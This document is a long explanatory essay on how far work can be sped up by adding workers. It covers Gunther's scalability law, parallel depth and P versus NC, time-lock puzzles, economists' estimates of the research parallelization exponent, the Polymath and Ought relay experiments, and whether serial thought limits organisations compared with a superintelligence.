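On Amdahl's law, an extra worker may add almost nothing but never does harm. Brooks's fourth curve, for jobs in which nearly every part affects the others, turns upward: beyond some team size the job takes longer. The performance analyst Neil Gunther found the same pattern in computer systems and added a term to describe it. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives the result, which he named the universal scalability law:

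output of p workers = p / (1 + σ(p − 1) + κp(p − 1))

Output here is a multiple of what one worker produces. The constant σ measures queueing for something that only one worker can use at a time, such as a test machine or the one person who approves changes. The constant κ measures the delay from keeping workers consistent with each other. It multiplies p(p − 1), twice the number of pairs, because in the worst case each worker has to check with every other. If κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with σ as the serial fraction.

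The next table uses σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001. Both values are invented.

| Workers | Output with queueing only | Output with queueing and consistency costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 3.9 |

Output peaks at √((1 − σ)/κ) workers, which is 31 here, and a team of 100 gets slightly less done than a team of ten. Because of the square root, doubling the team size at which output peaks requires cutting κ, the effort of keeping work consistent, to a quarter.

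Gunther derived the law from an old model of a factory in which machines break down and a single repairman fixes them one at a time. In this model, Amdahl's law describes the worst case, when all the machines break down at once and have to queue. If the breakdowns come at different times, the queue is shorter and the factory does better than Amdahl's law predicts. The same should be true of a team whose members need the same reviewer on different days. The consistency term appears when each repair also takes longer as more machines wait.

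Gunther called this last term analogous to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. In Web Performance Calendar, he gave the example of a kitchen where adding cooks to a late meal makes it later. But he fitted the formula to computers, and the analogy covers only part of what Brooks described. It includes communication but not training, so it describes how much a settled team of a given size gets done, but not what happens in the weeks after a late hire.

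Most software teams also seem to be smaller than the size at which their total output would peak. In the studies of open-source projects, doubling a team usually raised its total output, though by much less than double. How far a team is from that size probably depends on how its work fits together. Among the projects that Scholtes and colleagues studied, output per person fell least in Specs, a public index of more than 7,000 separate software libraries. Small groups look after different entries and hardly ever edit each other's files, so κ must be close to zero. Output per person fell most in Zend Framework 2, where developers constantly changed each other's code.

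### A new method can have less depth

Brent, Amdahl and Gunther all treated the steps of a task as fixed. But a dependency graph describes only one way of doing the task, and another way may have a very different graph.

Adding up 1,024 numbers is the standard example. One person keeping a running total does 1,023 additions, each of which needs the previous total, so the serial depth is 1,023. But 512 people can each add one pair, then 256 people can each add two of the results, and so on until one number is left after ten rounds. The total work is still 1,023 additions, but the depth is only 10. Sitchinava's *Brent's Scheduling Principle* uses the same method to find the smallest number in a list.

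A smaller team can also use the tree. *Brent's Theorem & Task Level Parallelism* calculates how many rounds each level takes by dividing its number of steps by the number of workers and rounding up. With 32 workers, the four largest levels take 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 rounds and the other six take one each, for a total of 36.

The running total looked serial only because people habitually work from the top of the list to the bottom. The tree works because the grouping of additions doesn't affect the sum. Many tasks lack this property, and reducing their depth usually takes extra work. Suppose two clerks are adding two very long numbers by hand, one taking the right half and the other the left. The clerk on the left can't begin without knowing whether the right half will carry a 1. With a third clerk, they can avoid the wait by having two clerks add the left half, one assuming a carry and the other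 assuming none, and discarding the wrong answer afterwards. The three finish in about half the time of a single clerk but do one and a half times the work. *Work & Span* warns programmers about this trade-off, since nobody has unlimited processors.

The amount of wasted work grows quickly when there are many such guesses in a row. Ten yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer, have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so a team that prepared for all of them would waste nearly all its work.

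A different method can sometimes reduce the depth of a calculation, which is the number of steps that must be done one after another. The determinant, for example, is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools and universities, clears the table one column at a time. Each column depends on the results of the one before, so the depth is at least n for a table with n columns. Berkowitz's algorithm does more arithmetic in total, but its depth grows only about as fast as the square of log n.

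### Is any problem serial in itself?

A problem would be serial in itself if every method for solving it were deep. Theorists make the question precise with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that one computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. NC contains the problems that many processors together can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, where the number of processors may grow as a power of n. (NC stands for "Nick's class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger.) For an input of a million items, log n is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² rounds needs about 400 rounds, while one that goes through the items one at a time needs a million.

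Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. If so, every problem that one computer can solve in reasonable time has a shallow method, although some of these methods have yet to be found. Most theorists believe that the classes differ.

The P-complete problems are the main candidates for problems in P that have no fast parallel method. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel method for it would give one for everything in P. One example is working out the final output of a diagram of logic gates in which each gate uses the outputs of earlier ones. The run of any ordinary program can be redrawn as such a diagram, so a fast parallel method for this problem would give one for every such program. The obvious method follows the wires from gate to gate, and no one knows a method that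 takes far fewer successive steps in all cases.

P-complete problems can still gain a great deal from more workers. In practice, programmers who use Gaussian elimination swap rows to keep rounding errors small, and working out which rows the method will swap is P-complete. But solving n equations this way takes about n³ operations, with a depth of only about n log n. For 10,000 equations, the total work is several million times the depth. Supercomputers divide the job among thousands of processors, far fewer than it could keep busy.

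Cryptographers have found a use for problems whose steps seem impossible to do at the same time. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret until someone has done a set number of steps in order. In each step, the solver squares a number, divides the result by a large number N, and keeps only the remainder to square in the next step.

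With N = 77 and a starting value of 2, repeatedly squaring and keeping the remainder after division by N gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on, and the tenth remainder is 16. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know that 77 = 7 × 11. Euler's theorem then lets them subtract multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power of 1,024, and 1,024 divided by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, N has hundreds of digits, so the remainders don't start repeating within any useful time, and only the maker knows the two factors.

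A thousand computers are little faster than one at repeated modular squaring, because each squaring needs the previous remainder. They can share only the multiplication inside each step. A faster computer does help. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary processor, and a group with purpose-built hardware needed about two months.

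A large team could also try to factor N instead of working through the squarings. Most of the work in the best published factoring methods divides very well, so puzzle makers choose an N too large for any team to factor in practice. The need to do the squarings one after another therefore depends on how hard factoring is.

No one has proved that repeated squaring needs its long chain of steps. As long as the number of squarings grows no faster than a power of N's length, the problem is in P, so a proof that no shallow method exists would prove that P and NC differ. The idea that some problems are inherently serial is a conjecture, supported mainly by decades of failure to find shallow methods.

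### Hardness assumptions in late 2026

Failure to find a faster method has recently proved to be unreliable evidence that none exists. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of cn, for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, pointed out that those conclusions have lost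 their support but may still be true. By late November, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) had given a simpler refutation.

The hypothesis was about total work, not depth, so refuting it does not show whether P equals NC. It does show that a hardness assumption can survive more than 25 years of expert attention and still be false. Such a discovery may also change little in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A proof that P equals NC might be just as useless for finishing real work sooner.

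A month later, AI confirmed a different hardness conjecture. The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that, unlike the determinant, it cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's proof that he was right, and OpenAI published its own proof the same day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ, the most famous of these conjectures, from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then raised it to 96% after the November proof. A similarly small change in confidence seems right for the conjecture that P and NC differ.

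Both questions still seem to be open. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) treats P versus NP as unsolved and advises readers not to expect an answer from AI soon. No one has reported a solution to P versus NC. Time-lock puzzles could fail before either conjecture does. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, predicted that new algorithms will break some of the codes now in use. If one of those algorithms factors large numbers quickly, anyone can use the puzzle maker's shortcut, whether or not P equals NC.

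### When nobody knows the graph

A programmer looking for a bug or a mathematician looking for a proof can't draw the dependency graph beforehand. Brent's bound still holds as long as the team notices which steps are ready and keeps everyone busy with them. But the manager can't work out a finishing date, because the total work and the graph's depth stay unknown until the end.

Much of the work in such a search also leads nowhere. Suppose a fault has ten possible causes, each takes a day to check, and only one is the actual cause. One programmer who checks them in turn finds it in 5.5 days on average. Ten programmers find it in one day but do ten days of work in total. Now suppose there are five such faults, and each stays hidden until someone has fixed the one before, as Brooks said of debugging. Ten programmers need five days, and one programmer needs 27.5 on average. The speed-up is the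 same as before, but an eleventh programmer would have nothing to check, and adding more could not reduce the time below five days without a different search method.

The complexity classes P and NC describe how solving time grows as inputs get larger without limit. They don't apply directly to a project like this, because a particular theorem or operating system is a single case. Even a proof that P and NC differ would not show that any particular idea takes ten years of sequential thought.

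The feeling of thinking one thought after another is also weak evidence that the work must be done in sequence. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that neurons take several milliseconds to respond, yet people recognise a picture in about half a second. So the brain can use only about a hundred steps in a row for a task that took programs of the time millions. Longer reasoning does seem to need more steps, both in people and in language models, which run only a fixed number of layers of computation for each word they produce. Even then, the chain of steps someone followed may be much longer than necessary.

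Once a team has enough people to work on every step as soon as it is ready, it can finish sooner only by doing the steps faster or by finding a method whose longest chain of dependent steps is shorter. A larger group may be more likely to include someone who thinks of such a method, but the search for one has its own dependency graph, which is also unknown.

Finished projects give some information about depth. If a team completes in 100 days a job that would have taken one person 1,000, then the longest chain of dependent steps in its method took at most 100 days. A team's failure to speed up shows much less, because the cause could be a long chain or the time spent coordinating.

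## How well does research divide among people?

Governments and companies often try to speed research up by hiring more researchers, even though nobody can know beforehand which parts of a research project will depend on which others. Twice as many researchers may make less than twice as much progress. Some will repeat work that others are already doing. All of them will spend time on coordination, such as agreeing who does what and reading each other's results. And some will have to wait for others to finish. For example, a chemist can't test a compound that no one has made yet.

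A public register of experiments in progress would reduce duplication, and splitting a field into topics that rarely overlap would reduce the need for coordination, but neither would shorten the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually combine all three effects in one number, which comes from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

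growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input (for example, the number of researchers), and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The parallelization exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. Multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the rate of progress by N^λ.

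In an earlier model by Paul Romer, β was zero and λ was one, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate permanently. Jones pointed out that the number of scientists in rich countries had risen several-fold since 1950 without any such rise in growth. His equation can account for this because it allows ideas to become harder to find and each extra researcher to add less than the last.

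The next table shows what different values of λ imply. The last two columns assume that every researcher costs the same and that technology changes little during the project.

| λ | Progress when researchers double | Researchers needed to finish in half the time | Cost of finishing in half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times | 2 times |
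| 0.6 | 1.52 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 2 times | no change |

For comparison, Gote and colleagues estimate that doubling the size of an open-source team cuts output per person by 13% to 21%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 to 0.8. Their estimate is for single teams writing code, while economists usually estimate λ for whole industries or countries, where extra researchers can start new projects instead of joining existing ones.

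### Estimates from 0.1 to 0.85

Most estimates come from comparing the number of new patents with the number of researchers, or with spending on research and development (R&D), across countries, industries or years. If countries with 10% more researchers have 2% more new patents, other things being equal, λ is about 0.2.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several of these studies. Samuel Kortum's patent equations for the United States gave values from 0.12 to 0.3, and those of Hall and colleagues gave 0.16 to 0.34. Gong and colleagues fitted a modified Romer model to the United States and Germany and got 0.10 to 0.48. Porter and Stern's simplest method gave 0.39 to 0.48 for the rich countries of the OECD, but their estimates ran from 0.20 to 0.85 when they allowed for knowledge crossing borders in different ways.

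*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals or authors favour certain results. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by the number of people doing it, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) estimates λ without using patents. It starts from studies that compare productivity growth in different industries with the share of output each industry spends on R&D, and takes from them 30% as a low estimate of the return. At that return, spending an extra 1% of output on R&D adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. American industry was spending about 2.2% of output on R&D, and productivity was growing by 1.25% a year. Raising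 R&D by a tenth would therefore take another 0.22% of output and add 0.066 points to growth, about 5% of 1.25. So 10% more research gives about 5% more progress, and λ is about 0.5.

Jones and Williams called this a lower bound, since official statistics miss much of what an economist would count as R&D. If the calculation uses total R&D, including the government's, instead of industry's alone, the share is 3.1% and λ is 0.74. With the original share and a return of 20% instead of 30%, λ would be 0.35. The bound's reliability depends on the industry studies behind it, in which it is hard to tell whether research causes growth or fast-growing industries can afford more research.

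The patent studies probably put λ too low. Jones and Williams distrusted them because the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century, even though research grew enormously. Errors in measuring research effort also tend to pull this kind of estimate towards zero. Consistent with this, Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables, a statistical method that can correct for such errors.

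People who need a value for software research mostly have to guess. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and said they knew of no good evidence about the value.

### Why the record fits many values of λ

Estimating λ is hard even with good data, because research effort and technology have both tended to grow steadily. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%. For growth to stay steady in Jones's equation, λ × 4% must equal β × 2%, so λ must be half of β. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 and a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.4 would therefore fit the record equally well.

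Those two pairs of values imply very different results if a government doubles its research workforce. With a λ of 1, growth would jump from 2% to 4% a year and then gradually fall back. With a λ of 0.2, it would rise only to 2.3%. In both cases technology would eventually be about 41% more advanced than without the doubling, but half of that gain would arrive within about 15 years if λ is 1 and would take more than 90 years if λ is 0.2.

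Economists can therefore measure the ratio of λ to β more reliably than λ itself. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a ratio of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues, assumes that λ is 0.4, and calculates β from those two numbers. A λ of 0.8 would fit the same ratio if β were twice as large.

To separate the two exponents, researchers need data from periods when research effort changed sharply, and they need to know whose effort to count. For computer chess, they could count only the few people working on the best programs, or everyone who writes game-playing software. The smaller group can grow much faster when a field is new. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of input fitted the record of progress significantly better than assuming that research effort made no difference.

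### What λ mixes together

Economists call the effect of a λ below 1 "stepping on toes", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Jones and Williams attributed it to duplication, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing or companies race for the same patent. Davidson and Houlden used Brooks's example of pregnancy, which illustrates steps that have to wait for earlier ones.

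Suppose a laboratory grows from ten researchers to twenty and its output rises by 41%, so λ appears to be 0.5. Any of these could be the reason:

- About 29% of the larger group's results repeat someone else's.
- Everyone in the larger group spends about 29% of the week on coordination that the smaller group didn't need.
- No one repeats anything or attends a meeting, but 6.6% of the work has to be done while everyone else waits.

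The explanations imply different results from adding more researchers. With a λ of 0.5, going from twenty researchers to forty would raise output by another 41%, and output could keep growing without limit as more were added. If waiting is the reason, Amdahl's law gives a rise of only 26%, and no number of researchers could do more than about 15 times the work of one. An exponent measured over a small range is therefore a poor guide to what a hundred times as many researchers would achieve.

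A fall in researchers' average ability also lowers estimates of λ, though it has nothing to do with dividing work. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argued that average ability has fallen substantially as the profession has grown, because the people best suited to research were likely to choose it anyway. If a field doubles in size and the newcomers are half as productive as the existing researchers, output rises by 50%. This gives an estimated λ of about 0.58, even if nobody duplicated work, spent time coordinating or waited for anyone else.

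Duplication is the easiest of the three to look for separately, because two people who make the same discovery often both leave a record. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count such cases. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project would be about 2.5%. Hill and Stein used a database in which structural biologists deposit their models of proteins before publication, and found that 2.9% of proteins involved more than one team.

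Patents show even less duplication. The US patent office used to hold a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014, or about one for every 5,000 successful applications.

If repeated discoveries were the only problem, λ would be close to 1. If 3% of projects are wasted now and doubling the number of researchers raised this to 6%, output would still rise by about 94%, for a λ of about 0.95. But the counts leave out people who gave up when they heard that someone else was ahead, as well as failures. If five laboratories try the same reaction and it doesn't work, usually none of them publishes, and a sixth may try it next year. New Things Under the Sun concludes that duplication is relatively common for ideas that researchers know will be big, so the average may understate the effort spent repeating the most important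 work.

### Paying to finish sooner

The cost of finishing a single project early also indicates how well research divides. If λ is constant within the project, each 1% cut in its duration raises the cost by about (1 − λ)/λ per cent. The increase would be about 1% if λ were 0.5, and about 4% if λ were 0.2.

For a book published in 1971, Edwin Mansfield and colleagues asked managers in American industry what particular innovations would have cost if the firm had taken more or less time over them. The estimated cost generally rose as the schedule got shorter, and each further reduction in time added more cost than the last. These estimates rest on the managers' judgement, since no firm develops the same product twice at different speeds. But the managers knew their own projects, which gives them an advantage over an economist counting patents.

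Frederic Scherer derived a similar curve from a mathematical model in the 1960s. He gave three reasons why haste costs money. Each extra engineer on a task adds less than the one before. A firm in a hurry starts later steps before the earlier results are in, and then has to redo some of the work. It also pays for several approaches at once, because it doesn't have time to wait to see whether the first one fails. Starting steps early is the same gamble the clerks took when they prepared for both values of a carried digit, except that an engineer often doesn't know how many possibilities there are.

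Richard Nelson had analysed rival approaches in 1961, also with a model. Suppose a company needs one working design and has three candidates, each with an independent 40% chance of working and each taking a team one year to try. Trying all three at once uses three team-years and gives a 78% chance of success within the year. Trying them one after another, and stopping at the first success, gives the same chance over three years but uses only about two team-years on average. Trying them all at once therefore takes about 50% more labour on average, but the company gets its answer almost a year sooner.

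Nelson's main point was that the company can drop designs before paying to finish them. The early stages of development are often cheap and teach engineers a lot about which design is best. If the first stage costs $5 million and the rest costs $95 million, taking four designs through the first stage and then dropping three costs only $15 million more than developing one design.

An economist looking only at successes would count the dropped designs as waste and conclude that λ was low, although paying for them may have been the right decision. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* also accepts that some duplication raises the chance that anyone succeeds, but argues that competing firms may duplicate far more than is useful. The benefit of trying several designs also depends on their failing for different reasons. If all three rely on the same untested material,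 trying them all may give little more than a 40% chance of success.

Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool made a broader claim in 1989, which they called "time compression diseconomies". They argued, without measuring it, that a firm that spends steadily on R&D for several years builds up more know-how than one that spends twice as much a year for half the time. They compared this to business students, who can't learn in one year what normally takes two, even with twice as much of everything except time. The argument is convincing for one person's learning, where each lesson builds on the one before. But a firm can also hire people who already know the subject, so its know-how can grow faster than one student's.

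### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether large numbers of people could solve a mathematical problem together. He proposed finding a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. Roughly, the theorem is that anyone who marks a fixed share of the grid's squares, however small, must complete a line if the grid has enough dimensions. A proof already existed, but it used advanced tools from another branch of mathematics, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. Anyone could join in, and he encouraged people to post small, half-formed ideas instead of going away to work alone.

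After 37 days, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. Michael Nielsen reports in *Reinventing Discovery* that 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totaling about 170,000 words. The participants published the proof under the shared name D. H. J. Polymath.

Five weeks is very fast for a result of this kind, but we don't know how long Gowers or any of the others would have needed alone. It also wasn't quite the mass collaboration he had asked about, since only 27 people took part in a project open to the whole world, and a few of them, including Terence Tao, were among the best mathematicians alive. One obstacle to joining was the length of the discussion. Someone who arrived in the fourth week had hundreds of technical comments to read before they could say anything new, although the participants wrote summaries and kept a wiki to help.

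A later project, Polymath8, worked on a problem that was easier to divide. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million, and Tao organised a group to lower that number. Zhang's argument had three stages, and each of the later stages needed little more than a number from the one before. A specialist could improve one stage without mastering the others, and programmers could help with the last by searching for suitable patterns of numbers. Within months the group had reduced 70 million to 4,680.

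Then James Maynard, working alone, found a different method and lowered the bound to 600. Tao independently found a similar method at about the same time, so the two duplicated work on an important problem. The group adopted the new method and lowered the bound to 246 in 2014. Many people working together were very good at improving a known method, but individuals found the better one. This is only one case and may not be typical, but it fits the distinction between dividing up the steps of a method and finding a method with different steps.

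Other Polymath projects stalled. One that started in 2010 on the Erdős discrepancy problem, about how evenly a sequence of plus and minus ones can balance, stopped without a proof. The proof came from one person, Tao, in 2015, and used a simplification that the group had found. The well-known successes probably make open collaboration look more effective than it usually is.

### Ten minutes each

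Participants in Polymath could read everything and stay as long as they liked. The research organisation Ought tested what happens when people can do neither. It was interested in "factored cognition", the hypothesis that people can solve hard intellectual problems by breaking them into small, self-contained pieces, each of which someone can solve without knowing the larger problem. Some AI researchers hoped to build capable systems by combining many short pieces of human-like thinking, which would work only if the hypothesis were true.

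Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for Ought's experiment, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *solving math problems by relay*. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. After ten minutes the player had to stop, and a new player took over the notes and the program. The relay ended when someone found the right answer. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

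The players started 40 problems and solved four of them in a total of 48 hours of work. If the estimate for a single player is right, one person could have solved at least 32 problems in that time, and possibly all 40. The comparison is rough, because the organisers didn't time anyone working alone on the same problems. Volunteers were also spread thinly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might improve with practice.

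The longest chain passed through 41 players, or almost seven hours of work, and failed because of a mistake in one line of the program. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, and ten minutes wasn't long enough for that. In another chain, the shared notes became so disorganised that later players spent their turns tidying them up.

One participant recalled sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read a ten-page document with no clear next step. Suppose a problem takes one person an hour once they understand it, and each player in the relay gets ten minutes. If each player spends five minutes reading, the relay needs 12 players and two hours. If the reading takes eight minutes, it needs 30 players and five hours. If it takes all ten, the relay never finishes, however many players there are. Reading time also tends to grow, because everyone who fails adds to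 the notes.

The same participant got the most done when an earlier player had left a well-defined task. One problem needed a quick way to test whether a number is prime, and someone could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The hypothesis predicts this for a self-contained piece, and it resembles how Polymath8 passed numbers between its stages. But someone first had to understand the whole problem well enough to see that the piece was needed, and nobody had more than ten minutes to do so.

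The relay tested only part of the hypothesis because its players worked one after another. It could show what is lost when one person hands a problem to another, but not whether dividing the problem saves time. In 2019 Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, which divided a question into a tree of smaller questions that people could answer separately. Someone still had to choose the smaller questions, and a fault like the one 41 players couldn't fix may not lie within any single question.

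## Does serial work limit how intelligent an organisation can be?

If some work takes a minimum time however many people share it, there may be problems that no organisation can solve by growing. The argument goes like this:

1. A growing organisation adds minds that work side by side.
2. Each of those minds still thinks at human speed.
3. Some problems need a long chain of thoughts that build on each other, or one mind that holds the whole problem at once.
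4. So hiring more people can't give an organisation the ability to solve such problems, or to solve them quickly.

Being unable to solve a problem is much worse than being slow to solve it, and the two conclusions depend on different premises.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms usually used in this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described three kinds of system that would greatly outperform today's best minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans can't manage in practice, much as chimpanzees can't do algebra.

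Bostrom thought that faster thinking helps most when a problem takes many steps that must be done in order, and that adding people helps most when they can split a problem into parts and check each part separately. He imagined a planet with a million times Earth's population but no better means of communication. Hundreds of thousands of scientists as good as Einstein would be alive at once, and he counted the civilisation as a collective superintelligence, but none of those scientists would think faster than Einstein did.

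*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to the book *Superintelligence*, suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can. Someone whose mind ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. The guide's answer to the objection that people in a group have different knowledge and approaches is that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This seems right if the mind also learns fast. At ten times human speed, it could learn ten professions in the time a person takes to learn one.

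*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the argument to companies. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work divides well. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, when no program could beat the top professionals, it would have picked its best player, done little better than that player could alone, and lost to the world champion. According to Arbital, companies have no basic speed advantage over their employees because "speed does not parallelize", and corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design.

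### Chess and science

Arbital also cites a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and anyone who cared to join over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with four young chess stars coordinating the analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, took the result as evidence that human minds combine badly, since thousands of brains had lost to one. He later added that the evidence was a good deal weaker than he had thought, because Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussion forum while they had no access to his thinking.

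The game also counts against Arbital's example about Go. Yudkowsky wrote that the World Team played at a far higher level than its strongest individual members, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into anything. Chess analysis divides fairly well, because different people can study the replies to different moves. The team also had time for this analysis, since each pair of moves took about two days. With five minutes per move, 5,000 voters would probably have helped little.

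Yudkowsky also argued from history that most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first came from "serial causal depth", the term he used for the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity and told other people about it. He thought an extra decade helps a science much more than extra scientists do, and pointed out that Intel had not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast.

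However, Yudkowsky thought it more plausible that science gains so little from extra people mainly because of bureaucracy and the way scientists organise their work, rather than because of long chains of discoveries. For example, he speculated that an organisation has room for only a few people to be important, and that everyone else senses this and stops trying. If so, a better-run organisation could go faster, and the poor return on extra scientists is not evidence of a serial limit.

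Problems may also have become harder. A researcher who commented on *Superintelligence 5* described work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple, but some years later a publishable one could require stacking flawless sheets of two materials, wiring them up and then destroying the surface under them. Progress per scientist would fall in such a field even if the work could be divided perfectly. Like estimates of the parallelization exponent, the historical record doesn't separate these causes.

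### What an organisation has that its members lack

The case for organisations starts from the fact that groups can do things individuals can't. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, draw most of their examples from animals. Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dark water. Each fish swims faster where the light is brighter and stays close to its neighbours, and together these habits turn the whole shoal towards the dark. In simulations, this works even though each fish detects only the light where it is and can't tell which direction is darker. A group can therefore solve at least some problems without any one member grasping the whole problem.

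Groups don't always do better than individuals. Pilgrim and colleagues report that an ant colony choosing between two nest sites does better than a single ant when the difference is hard to judge. The colony does worse when the difference is easy to judge, because it can amplify a few mistaken early reports.

Organisations also outlast their members. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours to think. No individual can finish a chain of thought longer than that, but a university or a scientific field can, as long as each generation needs less time to learn the earlier results than its predecessors needed to find them.

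Specialisation may matter even more, because it can speed up a chain of steps even when no two people work on it at once. Suppose a problem needs five steps in a fixed order, each from a different field. A specialist takes a week over a step, and anyone else has to study the field for ten weeks first. A specialist in one of the fields who works alone needs 1 + 4 × 11 = 45 weeks. Five specialists who pass the work along need five weeks, plus the time for handovers. They think no faster than the lone specialist, but they studied their fields in parallel, years before the problem came up. Arbital's claim that companies have no speed advantage is therefore true only of steps that every member can do equally well. A comment on the article *are corporations superintelligent* goes further and suggests that clever enough organisation might give human-level minds greater depth or even speed.

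An organisation can also prepare answers beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as anyone could, because the company's managers may have spent months working out the procedures. But this helps only with problems that someone has foreseen. Companies and governments seem slow compared with the people in them when they face a new problem.

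### Redesigning problems so that they divide

An organisation can sometimes change which steps depend on which. Engineers call a design modular if people can work on its parts separately, with little need to know what is inside the others. The idea comes largely from David Parnas, who advised hiding the inner workings of each part. Brooks at first rejected this advice.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes a list of titles and prints each title once starting from each of its words, so that readers can look it up under any of them. "War and Peace" would also appear as "and Peace War" and "Peace War and". A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but Parnas treats it as a large project.

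The obvious division gives each processing step its own module: one reads the titles, another produces the rotated versions, another puts them in alphabetical order, and another prints them. All these modules use the same tables in memory, so the groups writing them have to agree on the exact format before they can work separately. If someone later changes how the program stores the titles, every module has to change.

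In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision. For example, only the storage module contains the storage format, and the other modules call its functions to get what they need, such as the third letter of the second word of line five. The groups have to agree only on the names of these functions and the data they take. These decisions are simple, so the groups can start working separately much earlier.

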